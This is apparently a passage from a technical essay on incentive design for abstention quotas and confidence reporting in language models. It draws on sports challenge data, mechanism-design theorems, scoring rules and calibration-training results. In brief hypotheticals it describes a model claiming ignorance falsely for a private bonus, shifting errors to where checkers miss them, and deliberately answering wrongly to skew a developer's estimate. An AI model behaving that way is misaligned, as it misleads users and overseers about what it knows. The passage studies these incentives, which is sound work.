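An exact quota makes the end of the list worse. If the model has to abstain exactly once and has not yet done so, it must decline the last question even if it is certain of the answer. The earlier thresholds each move back by one place, to 50% with two questions left, 37.5% with three, and so on. The forced abstention is false half the time, since half of all questions fall above 50% confidence. Under the best policy, a forced abstention would occur in about 6% of ten-question lists.

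These effects depend on the model knowing where the list ends. If there is instead a 90% chance of another question after each one, lists still average ten questions, but the model never knows whether the current question is the last. The expected number of remaining questions is then the same at every position, so the threshold with one abstention left stays at 24%, and "I don't know" means the same thing wherever it appears. The expected gain is lower, at 0.58 points compared with 0.74 for a list of exactly ten, because the model sometimes saves its abstention for a later question and the list ends first.

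A quota can also refill. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a system that either releases a language model's answer or passes the question to human experts, whose unanswered questions build up in a queue of limited size. Each deferral takes up an expert's time and slows later deferrals, so the system should defer only when the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the combined loss from both effects. The resulting threshold depends on the time and the backlog, and it falls as the queue lengthens.

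In their main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing a question in each round. By their formula, the confidence threshold in the last round is 69% if the queue is empty and 9% if seven questions are waiting, one short of the maximum. The same confidence can therefore still lead to different replies under a refilling quota, but the difference depends on how busy the experts are rather than on how many questions remain, as it does with a fixed allowance.

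The system also has to learn how reliable the model's confidence is, and it sees the correct answer only for questions it defers. Saketos and colleagues measured confidence by how many of 20 sampled answers agreed. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 agreed. They measured each policy's losses relative to a policy given the true accuracies. On these questions, a policy that treated the agreement score as the probability of being right lost 20 to 65 times as much as the best learning policy. A system that tries to save deferrals too early may stop deferring at a confidence level after a few lucky results, and then it never gets the feedback that would correct it.

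### How well athletes spend a scarce challenge

Some sports give players only a few chances to contest an official's call, so researchers can check how well people ration a scarce right. *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis* (Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues, 2012) uses records from 35 men's tournaments played from 2006 to 2008. A player could usually make two failed challenges per set, and a successful challenge reversed the call without counting toward that limit. The main analysis used 2,008 challenges, of which 38% succeeded.

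The records did not include the calls that players let stand, so Abramitzky and colleagues inferred how cautious players were from how often their challenges succeeded. A player who challenges only when nearly sure will win more of his challenges. The results are consistent with players saving challenges for later in the set. Players won 40.5% of their challenges early in a set and 34.9% late in it. Late points also tend to matter more, but in most of the regressions that held a point's importance fixed, success rates still rose by about one percentage point for every 7 to 12 further points that the set was likely to last. Success rates were also 5 to 15 percentage points lower when a player had two challenges left than when he had one.

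Abramitzky and colleagues then solved for the best policy by working backwards, as in the recursion above. They estimate that the players' use of challenges raised the chance of winning a match by 1.55 percentage points, 97% of what the best policy would have added. Under other assumptions, the share ranges from 89% to almost 100%. Players who challenged as often but ignored which points mattered would have gained about 75% of the best policy's benefit.

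That result is impressive for decisions made in seconds, but it is weaker evidence than it looks that players save their challenges well. Abramitzky and colleagues note that a player who challenged every close call until he ran out of challenges would also have done quite well. Only about 2% of points bring a close call. A player who lost his last challenge at an average challenged point, with 28 points left in the set, had a 45% chance of needing it later. A model with two abstentions for ten questions will, on average, face five that it would otherwise decline, so saving abstentions matters much more.

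Baseball has newer and fuller data. Since 2026, Major League Baseball has let players ask an automated system to review an umpire's ball or strike call. Each team starts a game with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right. In *Challenge or Pass?*, Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026) reconstructed both the calls players contested and the ones they let stand. They worked out a policy for when to challenge from the first half of the season and tested it on 983 later games.

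The best policy again depends on how many challenges and how much of the game remain. In the first inning with no outs, a home batter should challenge a call whose correction is worth a tenth of a run only if he is at least 47% sure of success with two challenges left, or 61% sure with one. Both thresholds fall as the game nears its end. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues estimate that teams recovered 0.452 runs per game, about 84% of the 0.536 that the best policy would have recovered with players who saw the pitches equally well. The policy would have made more challenges than the teams did (6.14 per game against 4.59) and succeeded less often (43.8% of the time against 54.7%). These estimates take the recorded pitches as given and depend on a model of how precisely players see them.

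Players in both sports challenge too little. They may be saving their challenges for later, but the evidence for this is mixed. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, examined 146,725 calls that teams could have challenged and found that they challenged 7,381. Batters challenged only 19% to 30% of calls that were wrong by one to three inches. But at the same estimated chance of success, teams with one challenge left behaved much like teams with two, differing modestly and only when success was already likely. If saving were the main reason for the caution, teams should have been much more reluctant to use their last challenge.

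The effect is clearer at the end of the game. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* covers 4,452 challenges from the first part of the season. Teams with both challenges left won between 52% and 61% of their challenges in each of the first seven innings, but only 44% in the eighth and 36% in the ninth. Higher stakes late in close games may explain some of the drop, but it looks like players were using up challenges that were about to expire. The best policy would relax the standard for challenging gradually, whereas players seem to have held one standard for most of the game and then dropped it.

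Players may have other reasons to hold back from challenging. Abramitzky and colleagues point out that commentators mock bad challenges and treat a high success rate as a sign of skill. Training that punishes unnecessary abstentions could similarly discourage a model from saying "I don't know".

The largest difference from an abstention quota is that a successful challenge is not used up, so a player who is certain of success risks nothing by challenging. A model uses up an abstention even when it is certain that it doesn't know the answer. If a model with one abstention for ten questions got it back whenever its withheld answer would have been wrong, its threshold on the first question would rise from 13.9% to 27.4%, and its expected gain would rise from 0.74 points to 1.79. That is more than it would gain from two ordinary abstentions, even if it could see every question in advance. Athletes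 with refundable challenges therefore have much less reason to save them than a model with a fixed allowance, and their results probably understate how far a quota would distort a good strategist's reports.

### Ways to reduce the distortion

Showing the model all the questions first removes hoarding and, in the ten-question example, recovers the 0.13 points lost by deciding in order. This works for a test or a batch of documents, but not for a conversation, where later questions depend on earlier replies or don't exist yet.

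A fixed penalty per abstention works whether the model sees the questions all at once or one at a time. A penalty of 0.6 points, which matches a 20% cap on a large batch, makes the model abstain on any question where its confidence is below 20%, because abstaining on one question doesn't reduce how often it can abstain later. The model averages two abstentions per ten questions and gains 1.60 points before the penalty is subtracted. That is more than it gains under a strict cap of two, even if it knows its confidence on all ten questions in advance, because it can abstain four times on a hard list and not at all on an easy one. However, it would abstain more than twice on 32% of lists.

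Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, make the same substitution within a single answer. A model that reasons at length can give up at any point, so a budget for abstentions would have to cover every point of every answer together. They instead set a fixed reward for giving up, and the model stops when its expected score from continuing falls below that reward. In their tests, a probe estimated the chance of success. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard maths problems, Phi-3 got 16% right without abstaining. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the other methods tested.

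If a developer needs a hard cap and the questions arrive one at a time, the remaining option is for each reply to show how many abstentions and questions were left. Given the model's policy and the usual spread of its confidence, a user who sees that one abstention and ten questions were left can read "I don't know" as a confidence below 13.9%. The display helps even more with answers, because without it users can't tell whether the model chose to answer or had to. If the model answers the last question with an abstention still available, its confidence must be above 50%, and such answers are right 75% of the time on average. If it has no abstentions left, it has to answer regardless of its confidence, and the average is 50%.

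Publishing the count changes how users read the replies but not the replies themselves. The expected gain stays at 1.33, and the model still sometimes declines a question it is more likely to get right than one it answers later. Users also can't tell from the count which of the answers given after the quota ran out are bad. The model would have to state its confidence in each answer for users to identify them.

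## When a quota makes a biased reporter more truthful

In the cases so far, a quota only lowered scores, because the model's rewards matched what its users wanted. A quota can help if the model gains from saying "I don't know" too often, as it may after training that rewards easy refusals.

In a list of 100 questions, 30 on average are beyond the model. Its confidence is 10% on those and 90% on the rest. With L = 1, answering gains an expected 0.8 points at 90% confidence and loses 0.8 at 10%, so an honest model declines only the questions beyond it and scores 56 on average. If the model also gets a private bonus of one point for every abstention, abstaining beats answering on every question, and the model declines all 100, about 70 of them falsely.

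An exact quota of 30 fixes the total bonus at 30 points. The model can still choose which questions to decline, but it loses 1.6 points and earns no extra bonus each time it moves an abstention from a question it doesn't know to one it knows, so its best policy is now to decline the questions it doesn't know.

### Why exaggeration stops paying

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) proved in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* that the same kind of quota works for a wide range of group decisions. In their *linking mechanism*, people face many decisions of the same kind, and only they know how much they care about each one. Everyone reports a preference on every decision, and the frequencies of each person's reports must match the known distribution of preferences. The organiser then applies the desired rule as if every report were true.

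In one of their examples, two people vote on a series of choices between a and b. Each person's preference for b over a is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. The aim is to pick the option with more total support, and a coin toss settles ties. If there is only one vote, everyone claims to care strongly. Against an opponent whose reports are evenly spread, claiming 2 instead of 1 raises the chance of getting b from 5/8 to 7/8. But if voters have to report each of the four values on a quarter of the issues, claiming a 2 on one issue means giving up a 2 on another. A voter whose true values on two issues are 1 and 2 has an expected total value of 2.375 from reporting truthfully and 2.125 from swapping the two reports.

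The general proof works by undoing such swaps. Suppose someone's reports reshuffle her true preferences over some set of decisions. Replacing those reports with the truth leaves the frequencies unchanged, so on average it doesn't affect anyone else. If telling the truth made her worse off, the organiser could have built the reshuffling into the rule and made her better off without harming anyone else. Jackson and Sonnenschein assume that no such improvement to the rule is possible, a property called *ex ante Pareto efficiency*, so she can't gain by reshuffling.

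They cite a 1982 paper by Townsend as a forerunner. In it, one person insures another whose income varies. Limiting how often the insured person can claim a low income keeps the arrangement close to efficient. A claim of ignorance that no one can check raises a similar problem.

These results are proofs rather than experimental findings, and they assume that people choose their best strategy. As with hoarding, they apply to a language model only if it can see its remaining allowance or if it is scored on whole lists during training.

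### How many false reports remain

An exact quota still forces some needless abstentions or uninformed answers unless exactly 30 questions are beyond the model. Jackson and Sonnenschein call a strategy *approximately truthful* if it involves no more false reports than the quota forces. Here the number of forced false reports is the difference between 30 and the number of questions beyond the model.

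If each question independently has a 30% chance of being beyond the model, the gap averages about 3.6 false reports, compared with 70 without a quota. It grows only with the square root of the list's length, so a list of 10,000 questions produces about 37 false reports, or 0.37%. On the list of 100, the false reports lower the expected score from 56 to about 53. An unbiased model would also lose those three points, but with no benefit from the quota.

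The loss is smaller when confidence varies smoothly. With evenly spread confidence and an exact quota of 50 in 100, about four replies per list fall on the wrong side of the 50% threshold. Confidence on those questions is close to 50%, so the misplaced replies lower the score by only about a quarter of a point out of 25.

In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected the definition of approximate truthfulness. The original theorem stated that some equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating) has the fewest possible false reports. The proof had shown only that there is an equilibrium in which people don't reshuffle their true preferences. With three or more kinds of report, such an equilibrium can still contain more false reports than necessary.

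Suppose a model has to label one of three answers "certain", one "probable" and one "unknown", but it is certain of two and thinks the third probable. It could meet the quota with one false label by calling one of the certain answers unknown. If the penalty for that false label is large enough, the model does better by calling one certain answer probable and the probable one unknown, which makes two false labels. The corrected definition therefore multiplies the permitted number of false reports by the number of kinds of report minus one. The share of false reports still approaches zero as the list grows, so the theorem's main conclusion still holds. With only two kinds of report, answering and abstaining, the factor is one and the correction changes nothing.

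Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, derived a guarantee for lists of any length. With one reporter, K decisions, m kinds of report and a quota equal to the true base rates, the expected share of wrong decisions is at most

$$\frac{(m-1)^{3/2}}{2\sqrt{K}}.$$

This is 5% for 100 questions if the model can only answer or decline, and 14% if it can give three kinds of report. With three kinds, reaching 5% would take 800 questions. A quota on a plain "I don't know" therefore needs far fewer questions than a quota on several grades of doubt.

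With only two levels of confidence, seeing the whole list first doesn't change this count. The model can decline each question whose answer it doesn't know until its abstentions run out, so the forced false reports come at the end of the list. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that their mechanism also works over time if people care almost as much about later decisions as about earlier ones. Ball and Kattwinkel warn that with three or more kinds of report, a reporter who is indifferent about some decisions may use the least useful reports on those and save the rest. The resulting errors can persist however long the sequence is.

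### The quota has to match the base rate

Chance variation matters less on longer lists, but an error in the base rate matters just as much. If 20% of questions are beyond the model and the quota is 30%, the model has to falsely claim ignorance on 10% of questions, however long the list is. On a list of 10,000, setting the quota wrong by one percentage point forces about 100 false reports, compared with 37 from chance alone.

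An inaccurate quota can still make a strongly biased model more truthful. Without a quota, the model with the one-point bonus would say "I don't know" to every question, and if 20% of the questions were beyond it, 80% of those replies would be false. But if a model abstains unnecessarily on only five questions per hundred, a quota that is ten percentage points too high makes it less truthful.

The developer could instead deduct points for each abstention. With the one-point bonus, any deduction between 0.2 and 1.8 points makes the model answer what it knows and decline what it doesn't, whatever the mix of questions. But the developer has to know roughly how large the bonus is to set the deduction, whereas a quota works for a bonus of any size but needs the right base rate. Ball and Kattwinkel draw the same contrast between quotas and prices.

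They also consider two ways of making a quota less sensitive to the base rate, but a biased reporter can exploit both. If the developer allows anything from 25 to 35 abstentions, the model with the bonus will always use 35. If the developer estimates the base rate from trial questions that don't count, the model can claim ignorance more often on those to get a larger quota. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that no scheme without payments can produce the desired decisions across even a small range of base rates, unless those decisions are already the ones the reporter most prefers.

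A developer therefore needs an estimate that doesn't rely on the model's own claims of ignorance. The developer could grade the model's answers to a sample of questions it isn't allowed to decline, though a model could defeat this by answering some wrongly on purpose.

The base rate also has to hold for each list. Suppose the model can't answer 10% of the questions on half of the lists and 50% on the other half. A quota of 30 per hundred matches the average, but it forces the model to make about 20 false claims of ignorance per hundred questions on the easy lists and give about 20 answers it should have withheld on the hard ones. Making each list longer doesn't help, but applying one quota to many lists together does, as it did for the easier and harder batches.

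When there are several reporters, quotas offer some protection against their mistaken beliefs about one another. Ball and Kattwinkel describe two people voting for left, centre or right on many issues. A centrist who expects the other voter to lean right may vote left to compensate. If both must cast a third of their votes for each option, the centrist knows that the other's votes will balance and has no reason to compensate. A similar problem could arise when a developer combines several models' answers, if each model's best reply depended on how often the others abstained.

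### When the model ranks the questions differently

A quota controls how many questions the model declines but not which ones. The model will decline the right ones only if it gains most from abstaining on the questions that the overseer, meaning whoever relies on the replies, most wants it to decline. A flat bonus for every abstention keeps the model's ranking of questions the same as the overseer's, but checking some answers more than others can make the rankings differ.

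Suppose a model loses one point for an error if a checker catches it and nothing otherwise, and it can abstain on only one of two questions. On question A its confidence is 20%, and checkers catch 10% of errors. On question B its confidence is 40%, and checkers catch every error. The expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for answering A and 0.6 for answering B. The model therefore abstains on B and answers A, although it is less confident about A. It would abstain on A only if checkers caught more than 75% of errors on A.

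This is misplacement, and counting abstentions can't reveal it because the model has abstained exactly once. Replacing the quota with a penalty for each abstention wouldn't help, since any penalty between 0.08 and 0.6 leads to the same two replies. Allowing unlimited unpenalized abstentions and awarding a point for each correct answer wouldn't help either. Answering A would then be worth 0.12 on average and answering B −0.2, so the model would still answer A and abstain on B.

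Better checking would solve the problem. So would a penalty of ten points for each error caught on A, which would offset the one-in-ten chance of detection and raise the expected penalty to 0.8. But the developer would have to know how often checkers miss errors on each kind of question. Obscure questions are probably hard for both models and checkers, so uneven checking may shift abstentions away from the questions where they are most needed.

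Longer lists don't fix this kind of misplacement. In an example by Ball and Kattwinkel, one person knows what a public project is worth to her and to someone else, and each value is equally likely to be −2, 1 or 3. The efficient rule is to build the project if the two values total at least zero, but she would rather build it whenever her own value is positive. Both rules approve two-thirds of projects, so she can meet the quota while following her own rule, which gives the wrong decision in two cases out of nine.

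### Delegating to a reporter with an unknown bias

Agreement on the ranking is also central to *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2014), which studies how to delegate decisions to someone with unknown preferences. In one example, a school relies on a teacher to grade students. The school and the teacher agree that better students deserve higher grades, but the school doesn't know whether the teacher is too lenient, too harsh or biased in some more complicated way. If the school fixes how many of each grade the teacher can give, every such teacher does best by ranking the students honestly.

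Frankel proves that this is the best the school can do in the worst case if the teacher's bias might be extreme. If the school left the numbers open, some teachers would choose them to suit their bias, regardless of what the students had done. In another example, each decision is a number that should match a uniformly distributed quantity known only to the person deciding. With three decisions, a ranking recovers 50% of the benefit of full information, and with 100 decisions it recovers 98%. If the three decisions must be made one at a time, the best quota recovers only 30.5%.

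Deciding in order also makes agreement harder. In an example adapted from Frankel, each question is equally likely to be hopeless, middling or easy, and exactly one of two questions must get an "I don't know".

| Question | Overseer's gain from an abstention | Model's gain from an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeless | 10 | 10 |
| Middling | 9 | −9 |
| Easy | −10 | −10 |
| Average | 3 | −3 |

The overseer and the model rank the questions in the same order, so they would agree if they could see both at once. Suppose instead that the first question is middling and the second is still unknown. The overseer gains 9 if the model abstains now and expects to gain 3 if it abstains later, so the model should abstain now. But the model loses 9 by abstaining now and expects to lose only 3 by waiting, so it answers.

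A flat bonus for abstaining doesn't cause this disagreement, because it adds the same amount whether the model abstains now or later. Frankel shows that a quota cancels the effect of such a bonus even when decisions come one at a time. With an exact quota, a model with a flat bonus would therefore hold back abstentions just as an unbiased model does.

If the developer knows the direction of the model's bias, a cap can be enough. A cap of 30 works as well as an exact quota for the model with the one-point bonus, because that model always uses every abstention it is allowed. A cap would not constrain a model that gains from answering, so that model would need a minimum instead. In *Delegating Multiple Decisions*, Frankel (2016) finds that caps against a known bias come close to the ideal result when there are many independent decisions.

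Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, allow for a further unknown, which is how much the reporter is able to find out. A sender chooses how to investigate a question, and a receiver commits in advance to a rule for acting on the findings. The sender shares the receiver's goals but also gets some private benefit v(a) from each action a. As one application, they mention a generative AI agent whose training rewards depend on the style of its output rather than on the facts. If the receiver fixes the frequency q(a) of every action, the sender's expected private benefit is

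$$\sum_a q(a)\,v(a),$$

which is the same however the sender investigates. The sender then does best by choosing the investigation that is most useful to the receiver.

Judging each case on its merits does badly in the worst case. A sender who benefits from the default action can choose to find out nothing, and the receiver then loses the entire value of the information. Threatening to punish any sender who doesn't investigate in the best possible way works only if the receiver knows which investigations are possible. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a quota gives the best worst-case guarantee of any rule. But unlike a language model, their sender can't misstate the findings.

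The guarantee is much weaker if the private benefit varies from case to case, as it does under uneven checking. A quota is still the best rule in the worst case, but the receiver has to set it using only information it is certain to get. In the list of 100 questions, the model's average confidence is 66%, so answering everything gains 0.32 points per question. If the overseer can't count on learning which questions are too hard for the model, the safest quota is zero abstentions.

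## Limits on stated probabilities and proper scoring rules

So far the model could only answer or say "I don't know". A developer could instead have it attach a probability to every answer and limit how often that probability is low, since many answers in a row marked "20% sure" may be as unhelpful as many abstentions. A proper scoring rule normally makes it best for the model to state its true confidence, but this is no longer guaranteed under such a limit.

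A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy on each question taken separately, provided the reporter can state any probability and wants to maximize the expected sum of the scores. A limit on the number of low reports breaks the first condition, because a low report on one question can rule out a low report on another.

A tournament that rewards only the top rank breaks the second condition, and so does risk aversion. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) considers reporters who try to minimise the average of e^(−θs), where s is the score and θ measures their risk aversion. At θ = 1, such a reporter with a true confidence of 30% does best under the Brier score by stating about 36%. To make honesty optimal again, the designer has to choose scores that make the average of e^(−θs) lowest when reporters state their true confidence.

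### Rationing reports below 50%

Suppose a quota allows a model to state a probability below 50% on at most k questions. Under the Brier score, stating q when the true confidence is p adds (q − p)² to the expected penalty. A model that has used up this quota and has 30% confidence in its next answer does best by stating exactly 50%, which adds 0.04 to its expected penalty. If its confidence is 10%, it also states 50%, which adds 0.16.

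A model that sees the whole list should therefore use its low reports where its confidence is lowest and state 50% on the other questions it would have marked lower. In a large batch with evenly spread confidence and a 20% cap on low reports, it reports its confidence honestly when that is below 20% or above 50%, and states 50% otherwise. The cap adds 0.9 to the Brier penalty per hundred questions, and allowing one more low report would reduce the total penalty by about 0.09.

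Economists call this piling up at a limit *bunching*, and experimenters can test for it. In this batch, 30 of every hundred reports would be exactly 50%, none would fall between 20% and 50%, and the answers marked 50% would be right only 35% of the time. Models may favour round numbers anyway, so an experimenter would need to compare reports with and without the cap. Moving the limit to 40% would be a stronger test, because the spike should move with it.

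Bunching doesn't depend on the Brier score, because under any proper rule for a yes-or-no outcome, the expected score can't improve as the report moves further from the true probability in one direction. Tan and colleagues prove a similar result for models that can state only certain values, such as whole percentages. Under their honest reward schemes, the best report is either the nearest allowed value above the true probability or the nearest one below it.

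If the questions arrive one at a time, the model also saves low reports for later questions. With evenly spread confidence, two questions to go and one low report left, it should use that report only if its confidence is below 29.6%. At 30% confidence it therefore states 50%, even though the quota still allows an honest report. With ten questions to go, the cutoff is 11.6%. The corresponding cutoffs for a single abstention were 37.5% and 13.9%. The cutoffs are lower here because squaring gives the largest gaps more weight, so waiting for one is more worthwhile.

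### Forecasters with a limited budget

Economists and computer scientists have studied a related restriction in prediction markets. In Robin Hanson's *market scoring rule*, a market opens with a public forecast, which traders can change one after another. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of her forecast minus the score of the one she replaced. If she trades once and has enough money, she does best by changing the forecast to her true belief.

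A budget restricts this because a trader can lose a lot on a bold forecast. Suppose the forecast stands at 50% and she believes the probability is 10%. Under the Brier score, moving the forecast to 10% would lose her 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56 if the event happened. If her budget lets her lose only 0.24, her best forecast is 30%, the lowest she can make.

*Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (Fortnow and Sami, 2012) calls a scoring rule *budget-constrained truthful* if a trader always does best by moving the forecast in a straight line toward her belief, as far as her budget allows. All common scoring rules have this property when there are two outcomes. When there are three or more, no smooth rule that meets a mild further condition has it, and the common rules all meet that condition.

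The proof considers a trader who would lose her whole budget if outcome X happened. She can still adjust her forecast in a way that leaves her score under X unchanged but raises it if Y happens and lowers it if Z does. Her forecast can be the best one only if the ratio of her probabilities for Y and Z has one particular value. But the same forecast lies halfway between many pairs of starting points and beliefs, and that ratio differs from pair to pair, so the forecast can't be the best one for all of them.

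The property also fails for two independent yes-or-no events that share a budget, which is closer to a list of questions. Suppose both forecasts start at 50%, and a trader believes that the first event has a 10% chance and the second a 30% chance. Her budget lets her lose at most 0.15 in total under the Brier score. Moving both forecasts in proportion would take them to 40.7% and 45.4%. She does better by lowering the first to 36.8% and leaving the second at 50%, and she would do the same if her belief about the second event were anything from 29% to 71%. Fortnow and Sami prove that this kind of bunching also happens under every rule they consider for three outcomes. A whole region of beliefs leads to a single report, so later traders can't work out what she believed even if they know her budget.

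In *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets*, Devanur, Dudík and colleagues (2015) describe the best forecast a trader can afford as a mixture of her belief and the outcomes that would use up her whole budget. They also find that two traders with the same belief can move the market as far as one trader with their combined budget under a generalised logarithmic rule, but not always under the quadratic one. This result assumes that no outcome's payoffs are a weighted average of the other outcomes' payoffs, even with negative weights allowed. Repeated trading can correct much of the distortion caused by limited budgets. In simulations in *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (2025), a sequence of traders with limited budgets still brought the forecast to their belief. This correction isn't available when a model gives only one final report per question.

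Fortnow and Sami's remedy is to reduce the stakes and allow every report. When a trader's budget b is smaller than B, the largest loss that any allowed move could cause, she states her full belief and receives b/B of the usual payment, and the public forecast moves b/B of the way towards her report. In the single-event example, B is 1, so the forecast moves from 50% to 40.4%. This is a smaller move than under the ordinary rule, where she could reach 30%, but her best report is now 10%. The scheme assumes that traders can't exaggerate their budgets, which the market can enforce by taking deposits.

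A cap on the number of low reports is cruder than a money budget because a report of 49% counts as much toward the cap as a report of 1%. The model therefore has no reason to compromise between its true confidence and the lowest value that doesn't count toward the cap, so it states one or the other on each question.

### One simple score for each answering threshold

How much bunching harms a user depends on when she acts on an answer. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, describe a simple score for each threshold θ. Applied to answers, it charges θ if she acts on a wrong answer, 1 − θ if she ignores a right one, and nothing otherwise. Adding up these charges over all thresholds from 0 to 1 turns them into a score for the stated probability q. A wrong answer costs her θ at every threshold below q, and a right one costs 1 − θ at every threshold above it, so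 the totals are

$$\int_0^q \theta\,d\theta=\frac{q^2}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \int_q^1 (1-\theta)\,d\theta=\frac{(1-q)^2}{2}.$$

These are half the Brier penalties. The Brier score therefore gives every threshold equal weight, while the logarithmic score weights each threshold θ by 1/(θ(1−θ)), which emphasises those near 0 and 1, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains. Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted mixture of this kind. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces this result to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966, which Schervish generalised in 1989.

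In the mixture, a bunched report of 50% instead of an honest 30% affects only users whose thresholds lie between those values. A user with a threshold of 40% acts on an answer she should have ignored and loses 0.1 on average, while one with a threshold of 75% ignores the answer either way. Adding up the losses over all thresholds and doubling the result gives the Brier loss of 0.04. A developer who has to ration low reports would therefore do the least harm by setting the cutoff below the thresholds that matter to users.

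### Rationing abstentions but not probabilities

A developer could also limit only how often the model says "I don't know" and separately score its stated confidence on every question. The model would always produce its best answer and a confidence, even when the user sees only an abstention. Stating a confidence of 14% would not count against the quota, and if a tight cap led the model to guess early in a list, the user would see that it gave the guess a 14% chance of being right. The model might still save too many abstentions for later or use them on the wrong questions, but this would be visible from its confidence reports.

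The Brier penalty alone would again favour deliberately wrong answers stated with zero confidence. Adding one point for a correct answer, whether or not the user sees it, removes that incentive. At an honest confidence of p, the expected reward is then

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2,$$

which rises with p, so the model gains by giving its best answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) avoids the problem differently, by training only the confidence that a model states for an answer it has already given.

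Stated probabilities also must not count toward the quota. If graders count "20% sure" as an abstention, the quota again limits how often the model can state low probabilities, which gives it a reason to state higher ones. Rewarding the model for answers that pass a confidence filter would also bring back the incentive to misstate confidence.

Scoring confidence only on answered questions causes a less obvious failure. Abstaining then also avoids the Brier penalty, which averages p(1−p) for an honest report and is largest at 50%. If that penalty has weight k, answering is worth

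$$(1+L)p-L-k\,p(1-p).$$

With L = 1 and k = 1, the answering threshold rises from 50% to about 62%, but the model still declines its least-known questions first. Once k exceeds 1 + L, this order changes. At k = 4, answering loses an average of 1.25 points at 25% confidence but only 1.09 at 5%, so a model with one abstention left declines the question it knows better. Checking the calibration of the answered questions would not detect this misplacement, because their stated confidences are still honest. The confidences attached to abstentions would be uninformative, since the model could state any number without affecting its score.

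### Training models with a Brier term

Existing experiments test whether models can learn to report confidence when every question is scored, but they don't limit abstentions. Models start out reporting confidence poorly. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to state their confidence, and scored the results of acting on it across all thresholds. Ignoring every answer would have scored zero, but all twelve models scored below zero on SimpleQA. On average, users would have done better to ignore every answer than to rely on the stated confidence.

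In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty. This method, which they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the same reward as the separate-report proposal. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) arrived at the same reward by averaging an answer-or-abstain reward equally over all thresholds.

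Damani and colleagues measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On a version of HotpotQA with some passages removed, Qwen2.5-7B had an error of 0.03 after RLCR and 0.37 after training for correctness alone, with accuracy of 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. On maths, the errors were 0.10 and 0.26, and accuracy was almost the same. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its HotpotQA error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

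Accuracy depends on the exact form of the reward. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero. If a logarithmic penalty of the same weight replaces the Brier term in RLCR, the model gets a higher expected reward by giving up on any question where its confidence is below about 65%. On the easy questions in their modified HotpotQA, accuracy was 20.2% with that penalty and 63.2% with the RLCR reward, which roughly matched training for correctness alone.

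Even if honest reporting earns the best expected score, training a model to do it may reduce accuracy. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, the model got 40.0% right after correctness training when it also had to state its confidence, and 32.8% after RLCR. The gap was much smaller across five maths tests (57.4% against 56.5%), so the AIME24 result probably overstates the usual loss of accuracy. Ma and colleagues argue that when a model is overconfident, training it to be more accurate conflicts with training it to be better calibrated.

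Their alternative rewards the answer only for being correct and the words that state the confidence only for being accurate. This raised average accuracy to 60.8% and reduced calibration error slightly, from 0.139 with RLCR to 0.128. It is the closest test of a separate confidence report. However, their confidence reward isn't a proper score, because it uses the absolute distance from a target. If the target were only whether the answer was right, a model with 70% confidence would do best by stating 100%. They reduce this problem by mixing into the target the share of correct answers among several attempts at the same question.

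*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) provides a more recent comparison. Its method adds a second confidence, in the reasoning behind the answer, and further penalties based on it. The table shows its results for Qwen3-8B after training on maths. The last column gives the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| Training reward | Maths: accuracy | Maths: calibration error | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: calibration error | Other tasks: ranking |
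|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Behavioral Calibration | 66.0% | 0.17 | 51.4% | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy here, but on a Llama model with eight billion parameters it lowered maths accuracy from 59.5% to 52.1%. RL-ARC lowered it less, to 56.7%. RL-ARC's extra penalties also give the model an incentive to understate its confidence. If they had the same weight as the Brier term, a model that was right half the time would earn the highest reward by stating 40%. This incentive may help a model that starts out overconfident, but it means a lower calibration error doesn't show that honest reporting is the best strategy.

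The ranking column matters most for a quota, which depends on the order of the confidences. Even with RL-ARC, a wrong answer gets a higher confidence than a right one about three times in ten on unfamiliar tasks. A model that used these confidences to choose which questions to abstain on under a quota would therefore misplace many of its abstentions, even if it reported every confidence as honestly as it could.

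## Strategic reporting by human forecasters

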